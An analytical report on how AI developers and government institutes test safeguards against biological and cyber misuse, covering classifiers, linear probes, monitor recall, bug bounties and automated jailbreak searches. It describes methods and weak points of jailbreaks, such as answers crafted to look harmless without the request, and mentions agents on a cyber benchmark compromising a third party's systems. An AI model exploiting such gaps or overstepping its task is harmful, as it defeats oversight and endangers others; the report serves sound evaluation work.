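There is little evidence that the improved classifiers were weaker than the early version, even though the early version survived more hours of attack. If a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average in both tests, the private bounty would still have ended without one about 28% of the time. The two tests also had different questions and subjects.

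Anthropic argued that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses they exploited. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could spend more than a week trying.

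### Joint checks and a cheaper first stage

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic describe how later testers got around the pair of classifiers. The second classifier was not given the request, so testers could get past it with answers that look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question. Two of these attacks also made the model less accurate, cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

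Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as it is generated. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a small classifier that screens all traffic first and passes on only what looks suspicious. This first stage can be cheap and oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

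The first stage of the final version is a linear probe, which needs even less computation. While a model writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a danger score. This takes little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

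Probes are hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer before it is complete. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous later, ordinary training would push the probe's estimate toward 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in the text in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens. Where z is low, the position hardly counts, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm has a high z and gets a heavy penalty.

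If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works well because a probe and an ordinary classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two ordinary classifiers are.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 5,500 to the second stage, and the system flagged about 50 for refusal.

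Anthropic had people attack each version, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called an attack high-risk if the attack got the model to answer more than five of the questions at the half-detail standard.

| Version | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer checks | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
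| Joint check | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Joint check in two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two stages, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The clearest result is that the final version uses about one fortieth as much computing as the plain joint check. The drop in refusals is smaller than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but the old pair's rate had already fallen to 0.073% by the time of their tests. Both intermediate versions also refused less than the final one.

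In 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, testers also found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any version they tested, but the numbers are too small to establish that. At the old pair's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate of either intermediate version, they would produce one or none about half the time.

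The evidence for joint checks in general is stronger. Attackers made 8 high-risk finds in 993,000 attempts against the three versions that use them, less than half the rate for the old pair. If joint checks made no difference, a gap that favourable to them would occur only about 4% of the time. Attackers found four universal jailbreaks of the old pair, after 27 hours on average, and one of the plain joint check, after 100 hours. The bounty produced none for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty broke that version with automated tools and a lot of effort.

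### OpenAI's monitors and the limits of recall

Anthropic's headline results come from people attacking its classifiers. For its biology monitors, OpenAI publishes recall, the share of dangerous cases in a test set that a monitor catches. It reports that GPT-5.6's recall in biology is 94.8% overall, 87.7% at the prompt and 89.7% at the answer. The test set mixes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted to be sure of catching, and synthetic examples of behaviour that hadn't yet appeared in real use. Biology experts checked the examples.

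These figures suggest that the check on the prompt and the check on the answer often miss the same cases, assuming "overall" means that at least one of them caught the case. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 1.3% of cases (12.3% × 10.3%). The system missed 5.2%, about four times as many, and about 42% of the cases that got past the prompt check also got past the answer check. Some requests are evidently hard for both checks, as one would expect when the same monitor reads both sides of a borderline conversation.

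A high recall is good evidence that the monitors recognise the kinds of danger OpenAI has thought of, and a drop between two models on the same test set would be a useful warning. High recall is much weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform against an adversary, who doesn't pick requests at random from OpenAI's test set. Suppose an attacker needs five answers. If each request had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past the monitors, the chance of all five getting past on the first try would be about 1 in 2.6 million. With a universal jailbreak, all five would get past nearly every time, and recall on the test set could still be 94.8%.

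In Anthropic's 2025 automated test on chemical weapons, no single way of transforming the prompts got answers to all ten questions. Anthropic took this as a sign that its classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks, but in the public challenge on the same subject that year, a team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

Recall also doesn't measure how often a monitor blocks harmless requests. A monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%, and Anthropic's early version blocked many harmless requests. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate alongside its recall figures, so outsiders can't tell how often its monitors block ordinary biology requests while catching 94.8% of the dangerous ones.

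OpenAI does report both kinds of error for the model's own training, the layer beneath the monitors. It published the scores below with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. They run from 0 to 1 and are for the model alone, with the monitors off.

| Type of biology request | Desired behaviour | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
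| Dual use | Safe response | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | No needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much more willing than GPT-5.5 to help with harmless biology, but slightly less safe on dangerous requests. Astra's unsafe responses to severe requests, by contrast, fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while its needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. That looks like a good tradeoff, at least for this layer.

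OpenAI also tested Astra's refusals against a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, including some about biology. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the test harder to pass by memorising known attacks. In a separate test, automated attackers adapted to the model's replies, and OpenAI counted a series of attempts as a successful defence only if the model withstood every one. Adaptive tests like this resemble real attacks more closely than measurements of recall do. But this one covers only the model's refusals, so the monitors would still need their own adaptive test.

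In OpenAI's main biological scenario, a novice tries to produce a known pathogen and keeps probing for dual-use information, while refusals, blocks and bans slow the novice down. OpenAI has three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, which it uses to check its safeguards at every stage of a weapons project. It keeps the details private but has shown them to selected outside experts. It is developing four more scenarios for the more dangerous case in which an expert designs a new pathogen, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to help define them.

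### What the safeguards cost legitimate biology

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with the classifiers against harmful chemical and biological use that all its recent top models have. It also added new classifiers that restrict frontier biology research, whether or not anyone mentions a weapon.

Anthropic added them because it was no longer confident that the model fell below its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. It judged that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, did fall below the threshold, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

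An exercise in plant biology produced the result that most worried Anthropic (2026). It gave six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

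The exercise included only six teams, and nobody tested their plans in a laboratory. In other exercises, reviewers found that the model produced few original ideas and sometimes carried out plans after identifying flaws in them. Still, a model that enables a generalist to outperform specialists at protecting crops might do the same for someone who wants to cause harm. The exercise is also a fair measure of how much help legitimate researchers lose when a classifier sends their questions to a weaker model.

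Anthropic says it chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because narrowing the classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. It gives two examples of legitimate research that is hard to separate from misuse. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm can describe a project in the same terms.

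Anthropic expected the broad block to frustrate legitimate users, and users did complain about Fable. The company's next model, Opus 5, addressed some of these complaints. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5 answers questions about biology, chemistry and the life sciences without passing them to another model, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those areas. Biologists whose questions trigger Fable 5's classifiers can therefore still get help from Opus 5, though it isn't the strongest model.

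The low refusal rates that developers publish can hide this problem because they average over all users. If 1% of all requests concerned biology (an invented figure) and every refusal fell on them, a refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic would mean that 5% of biology requests were refused. Both of Anthropic's papers found signs that refusals cluster in this way. In the first, the classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry. In the second, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A refusal rate for working biologists would be more informative than the overall rate.

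Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026 using the method from 2025. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then verified that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use content. Patients, students and clinicians benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic admits that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

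Both companies now offer professionals a way around the general block. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted people and organisations access to models with looser biological safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is open only to organisations. Vetting helps established laboratories most, because a student or independent researcher with a legitimate question may have no institution to vouch for them.

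Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model again places it above CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty, although its unrestricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, leads on most of the company's life-science benchmarks. The card has a section on attempts to break the cyber safeguards but none for biology. The biological safeguards still need a new test, because attackers have had three more months to study them and a stronger model gives attackers more reason to try to break them.

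## How do developers test safeguards against cyber misuse?

OpenAI and Anthropic build their cyber safeguards from the same parts as their biological ones: trained refusals, a quick first check on all traffic and a slower model that decides what to block. The cyber safeguards are harder to test, mainly because most cyber requests are dual use, so testers can disagree about whether an answer was harmful, and because serious attacks are long agentic tasks. A jailbreak has to keep working while the model makes hundreds of tool calls, such as running a program or reading a file, any of which might trigger a block.

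Cyber tests have a big advantage over biology tests because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and a computer can check which. Biology testers have to compare an answer with a reference text, since they won't grow a pathogen to see if the instructions were right. In Anthropic's internal cyber tests, the model works towards a concrete goal in a sealed-off computer environment, and a program checks whether it reached the goal.

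Such tests carry their own risk because the model is actually carrying out attacks. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents working on the cyber benchmark ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to improve its isolation and monitoring.

### Four categories and a safety margin

The developer has to decide what the safeguards should block before testers can count jailbreaks. Anthropic published its categories for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026.

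| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
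| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The prohibited activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders, though Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading detection. In the high-risk category, whether work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier can't determine either from the text of a request.

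The line between the two dual-use categories also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would get the lowest severity rating, because every scanner detects the flaw. This rule makes sense as a measure of harm but is awkward for a classifier to apply, since it is hard to know how difficult a flaw is to find before someone has found it.

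OpenAI puts more weight on scale and autonomy. Its policy for GPT-5.6 allowed people to use the model to look for flaws in code, but restricted long automated searches for flaws and chains of exploits against other people's live systems. A single step can look the same in a permitted project as in a forbidden one, so a tester often has to judge the whole conversation.

Both companies handle the uncertainty by blocking more requests than they would like. A classifier gives each request a score, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so a stricter threshold catches more of both. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 cyber requests are harmful. One threshold stops 90 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, while a stricter threshold stops 98 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. The stricter threshold blocks about 160 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one.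 That could be worth it if answering the extra eight harmful requests would help someone write a worm, but not if it would only help someone scan a public website.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through. The larger margin mostly hurts defenders, whose blocked requests usually go to the weaker Opus 4.8.

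How much users lose by getting the weaker model, Opus 4.8, depends on the task. Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known software flaw from a description, Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.1% of the time and Mythos 5 83.8%. When the task was to write a working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. A penetration tester who needs an exploit therefore loses much more than someone confirming a known flaw, who loses little.

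OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models. The increase alone doesn't show that the safeguards improved, because blocking more borderline requests could also produce it. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards hindered legitimate users and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Before Astra's release in September, it again warned that the safeguards would interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intends.

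With Fable 5.1, also released in September, Anthropic began allowing any user to ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software usually ships. Defenders tend to have the source code of the software they protect, which attackers often lack.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable. But it found that the new classifiers blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, though still more than Claude Opus 5's. A wider margin can still produce fewer mistaken blocks if the new classifiers are better at distinguishing defensive work from misuse.

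### OpenAI's automated search

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 for 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip. It used several automated methods, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which attacks work. It then tested the jailbreaks on CyberGym to see whether they worked across many tasks and whether they made the model worse at hacking. An attack counted as successful on a task only if it got past every safeguard, across hundreds of tool calls, and the model solved the task.

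| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Best universal jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Same jailbreak, first version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak left the model's skill almost intact, so blocking caused nearly all of the fall to 10.0%. The safeguards can cause a fall that large even if they detect the attack on only a small fraction of calls. For example, if every task took 200 calls and the safeguards had the same independent chance of stopping the attack at each one, a chance of about 1% per call would be enough to reduce 83% to 10%.

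With a 3% chance of a block on each call, the attack would solve about 0.2% of the tasks, or 3 of CyberGym's 1,507. But a task of only 20 calls would avoid a block 54% of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Real tasks vary in length and real blocks aren't independent, but the example shows that an attack can score near zero on long tasks and still often succeed on short ones. This is acceptable if serious harm takes hundreds of steps, as OpenAI assumes, but less so if a skilled attacker needs help with only one part of an operation.

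The 0% also applies to a single attack, which OpenAI had already used to decide how to strengthen the safeguards, so the final test mostly shows that the repair worked. A different attack could exploit a weakness that the repair didn't fix. The score of the best attack from a new search of the same size would be a better measure of the finished safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't give one. Other successful attacks probably existed, since the UK's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch.

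The recall of OpenAI's monitor is another reason for caution. On the deliberately difficult test set described earlier, OpenAI reports that the monitor caught 80.6% of the cyber cases overall. The check on the prompt caught 74.9%, and the check on the answer caught 79.8%. If "overall" again means that at least one of the two checks caught the case, the prompt check adds less than one percentage point to what the answer check catches alone.

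Both checks missed 19.4% of the cases, compared with the roughly 5% expected if their mistakes were independent. About 77% of the cyber cases that got past the prompt check also got past the answer check, compared with about 42% in biology. Dual use is a likely reason, because if a request could plausibly come from a defender, the answer will often look just as innocent.

A monitor that misses one case in five may miss fewer than one in five long attacks, because each attack gives it many chances to detect the misuse. The extra chances help only if the misses are fairly independent of each other. A universal jailbreak that hides the purpose of the work from the monitor could hide it at every step.

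### Fixed and adaptive attacks on GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The test covers only the model's own refusals.

The comparison favors Astra, though, because automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI says this is why those models did badly. Astra would presumably do worse on prompts developed against it. Scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 98.1% on OpenAI's cyber safety test based on real traffic.

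As with the biology prompts, half of the cyber prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, but the published score combines the two halves. If Astra refused every prompt from the familiar half, a total of 91.5% would mean it refused only 83% of the unfamiliar half. Separate scores would show how well the training generalises, which matters more to someone defending against real attackers than the average score.

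The improvement is large, but an attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt has an independent 91.5% chance of failing. The chance that all ten of ten attempts fail is then 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%. The table extends this hypothetical example to other refusal rates and numbers of attempts.

| Refusal rate per attempt | Withstands 5 attempts | Withstands 10 | Withstands 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
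| 59% | 7% | 0.5% | Practically 0% |
| 91.5% | 64% | 41% | 1% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would need about 2.4 attempts on average to get past a model that refuses 59% of the time, and about 12 to get past one that refuses 91.5%. Twelve attempts take little time, so refusals alone won't stop a determined person. But they help the other layers, because each failed attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

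Assuming that attempts are independent is reasonable if an attacker picks each prompt at random from a large and varied set. An attacker who keeps sending the same prompt will mostly get the same result, so extra attempts raise the chance of success by less than the table shows. If the attacker learns from each refusal, they may need fewer attempts than the table shows.

The adaptive test described earlier covers the last possibility. The model has to withstand every attempt in the attacker's budget, which is OpenAI's term for the number of attempts an attacker gets. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers differed considerably from those in its training. This is stronger evidence than the 91.5% figure because the attackers could adjust to Astra instead of relying on prompts written for its predecessors.

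OpenAI also tested Astra together with all its safeguards. To test the cyber safeguards, it used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building working exploits from known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI first repeated the cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models, and also tried systematic variations on established attacks. Neither approach produced a qualifying exploit.

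OpenAI then searched for new kinds of attack and found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, even though the same safeguards had stopped every earlier cyber jailbreak in the test. It added protections against the new jailbreaks and says it continues to test those protections. Blocking old attacks hinders anyone who copies a published method, but it doesn't show much about whether the safeguards would stop an attacker who can invent a new one.

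OpenAI estimates that one part of this search used 200,000 GPU-hours. The estimate leaves out the rest of the search and the computing that the attacking models used, and OpenAI's attackers had become more efficient, so it doesn't show that OpenAI searched less than it did for GPT-5.6. The attackers could also see Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users can't. That access should help them find more per hour, so the total doesn't show how much computing an outsider would need.

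### The launch evidence for Fable 5

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The classifiers use the same two-stage design as the biology classifiers, but Anthropic trained them mostly on long agentic tasks because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

Most of the tests used a set of realistic offensive tasks, including developing ransomware and compromising a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that the weaker models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if testers couldn't get Fable 5 to complete one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

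The most widely quoted result comes from a bug bounty that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan. By June 5, 2026, participants in the public part had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Two people or teams had each got past the safeguards on a single task. In each case, the task was one of the simpler, more dual-use ones, and the methods had to be tailored to it.

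Those participants attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, though it was protected by the same classifier and a similar probe. Only the private part of the bounty used Fable 5, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. At the public bounty's average pace of 36 seconds per attempt, 2,000 submissions would take about 20 hours. The private testers may well have spent longer on each one, but the 1,000-hour figure is mainly evidence about the design of the safeguards and only indirectly about Fable 5.

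The average of 36 seconds also suggests that much of the public effort went into quick tries, whereas a patient attacker might spend days on one approach. Anthropic notes that participants couldn't run highly automated attacks, because they had no access through the developer interface, and couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Real attackers can often do both. Anthropic found the private bounty so difficult for participants that it began paying them by the hour to keep them engaged.

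Anthropic's internal test fills some of these gaps. It uses an automated attacker, based on a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training, that tries to get another model to complete short cyber tasks. The attacker has up to 400 turns per run. It can break the task into smaller pieces, and when it is blocked, it can go back and try something else.

This attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its normal safeguards. Fable 5 completed 5%. Anthropic doesn't see that 5% as a significant weakness because some of the tasks are simple and dual use. Since the attacker was the same each time, the drop from 57% to 5% reflects a real difference in protection against that kind of attack.

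The 5% figure may understate what a skilled person could achieve. Anthropic improved its classifiers by training them on attacks from internal automated red-teamers. If those included the attacker from this test or a similar one, the classifiers had already been trained on many of its methods. OpenAI avoided this problem by testing with an attacker it had kept out of training. The attacker behind the 5% figure was also a weaker model than Fable 5, and anyone can now pay to use a stronger one.

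An outside partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on Fable 5, using single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. According to Anthropic, the model complied with none of the harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak. This suggests that the safeguards work against people who copy a method from the internet, but it is weak evidence that they work against more skilled attackers, because the attacks were static and Anthropic could have prepared for them. The UK institute's testers developed their own method and got answers to single cyber questions within a few hours.

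Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench 410 times, with up to 300 turns per run and no attempt to hide what the user was doing. The classifiers flagged 407 of the runs, and the first flag came after 27 turns on average. That is early enough for a task that takes hundreds of turns, but a shorter task might be finished before the first flag, which is the same weakness as in the 20-call example above.

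### From "universal" to "critical"

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reran the automated attacker with two tasks removed and seven added. It ran the test eight times on each model to get more precise results. It also improved the checks that catch the attacker cheating, and added a monitor for attempts to escape the test environment. Because the tasks had changed, Anthropic retested Fable 5 too, and the new results shouldn't be compared with the 5% from June. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

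Anthropic also tested its classifiers on examples from its harmful cyber categories, and Fable 5.1's flagged essentially all of them. This doesn't show that they are better than OpenAI's monitor, which scored 80.6%, because OpenAI filled its test set with borderline cases. Since the classifiers already score almost perfectly on Anthropic's test, Anthropic needs harder examples, ideally disguised ones, to measure any further improvement.

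In June, Anthropic's main claim about Fable 5 was that its bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. In September, its main claim about Fable 5.1 was that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which it said was still true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. The new term comes from Anthropic's draft severity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below.

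The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Anthropic adds up the four ratings to get a minimum level, which it can raise at its discretion but not lower. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester keeps secret, gets zero for how easy it is to obtain.

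"No critical jailbreak" is therefore a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak". A jailbreak could work on every cyber task and still not count as critical because it was hard to find. There is no sign that Anthropic changed its wording to hide such a jailbreak, and one of the firms it hired to attack Fable 5.1 reported no universal jailbreak.

The scale makes sense because a method known only to one trusted expert is less dangerous than one anyone can download. But that part of the rating can become outdated in a day if the expert publishes the method or an attacker discovers it independently. Readers would learn more if developers reported both the severity rating and whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system, which could settle how to report the two together.

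## What have government institutes and hired testers found?

Anthropic and OpenAI also let outsiders attack their safeguards before release. Some of these testers work for governments, mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others work for private companies and nonprofits. AISI's results have been the worst for developers. Davies says his team at AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested. The private testers' results look better for developers, but the public knows much less about the testers' methods.

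### Who the testers are and what they can see

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer has a large say in when testing starts and how much the testers see.

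The EU has stricter rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, though their own staff can do it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the act, generally calls for them to use qualified independent evaluators as well. Exceptions include cases where a model is no riskier than one already assessed, or where the company looks for a suitable evaluator early on and can't find one.

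AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 with unusually extensive grey-box access. Its testers saw unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. They could also use versions of the models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI switched off certain protections so that the testers could study others separately, and it disabled account bans for them.

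For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed all its outside testers the classifier verdicts and monitor reasoning, and also gave AISI the exact wording of its policies. The four private organisations, which OpenAI doesn't name, started testing on June 3, 2026, five weeks before the date on the system card.

AISI publishes some of its findings itself. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarises one such account, which covers a universal jailbreak. The public usually learns what private testers found from the developer's system card, in the developer's words. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, for example, omit how many jailbreaks its private testers found and how many hours they worked.

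Both kinds of tester have reasons to stay on good terms with the developer, since a hired firm wants more contracts and AISI needs to be invited back. OpenAI's system cards have nonetheless included AISI's most damaging results, but outsiders can't tell whether there were other tests that neither side reported.

### AISI's results

| Target | What AISI's testers achieved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | Jailbreaks of both | About 10 minutes for the earlier model, over 7 hours for the later one |
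| One model, after the release of GPT-5 | Jailbreaks in biology and on other harmful topics | About 5 hours for biology, about 10 minutes for the others |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Prohibited answers to every cyber query OpenAI supplied | 6 hours |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A cyber jailbreak for single exchanges, later extended to agentic work | Hours, then days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing | Often within hours |

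The first row matches a figure in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. According to the report, this progress applies only to certain categories of malicious request.

Davies thinks little of this progress came from models getting smarter. He tested this by comparing models in a jailbreaking competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, using their scores on a test of difficult science questions as a rough measure of capability. The more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, although some researchers had expected a sufficiently capable model to recognise attempts to misuse it. If Davies is right, a developer can't count on its next model being more resistant just because it is more intelligent.

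AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by retraining its classifiers and to others by changing the product or how it enforced its policies.

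Several of the flaws were in how OpenAI had connected the safeguards to its products. Harmful text could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Measuring a classifier's accuracy on a test set would not reveal such a flaw, because the text never reaches the classifier. The bug in Anthropic's private bounty was similar, in that it let text through after a classifier had flagged it. Both are reasons to test the finished product as well as its parts.

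By the end, the AI Security Institute (AISI) considered the full system substantially stronger. Universal attacks were still possible, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags while the testers were developing them. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which Anthropic and OpenAI saw before its publication in February 2026, describes an automated attack that got answers on biological misuse past Anthropic's classifiers. People had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking those classifiers and had produced only one fully successful jailbreak.

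The GPT-5.5 result was the clearest failure of a safeguard up to then. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query the company provided, including in agentic settings with many turns. That would meet almost any definition of "universal", at least for the kinds of request on OpenAI's list. OpenAI doesn't say how many queries it provided. If it provided 20, for example, success on all of them would imply a true success rate above about 86%, at 95% confidence.

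AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve its skill on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI defends its cyber safeguards partly by arguing that a model does worse work when each turn needs a separate jailbreak. An attacker with one of AISI's methods would apparently have avoided that loss of quality.

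It is less clear whether AISI found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The think tank CNAS (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agentic work over many turns within days. Anthropic apparently didn't count this as universal, because it wrote on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak yet. The method may have worked for only some kinds of cyber task, or it may have fallen short of Anthropic's strict definition, which requires the model to respond as if it had no safeguards. But AISI had clearly made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and much faster than the 1,000 hours of unsuccessful bounty work would suggest.

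### What the times can and can't show

The time AISI took to jailbreak models rose from minutes to hours in 2025, but there is no clear sign of a further rise in 2026. The later tests can't be fairly compared with the earlier biology tests because they were mostly about cybersecurity, where dual use makes blocking harder. AISI's testers had also improved. If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, the time to jailbreak stays the same, even though the newer safeguards would hold up much longer against the older methods.

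The time taken to find one jailbreak is also a poor guide to the average. If AISI's testers had the same chance of success in every hour of work on GPT-5.5, one find after 6 hours would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from 1.6 to 237 hours. Three separate finds after 6 hours each would narrow the range to between 2.5 and 29 hours. The repeated finds in GPT-5.6 are therefore stronger evidence of weak safeguards than the single find in GPT-5.5, although OpenAI changed the safeguards between rounds and AISI's testers learned from each round.

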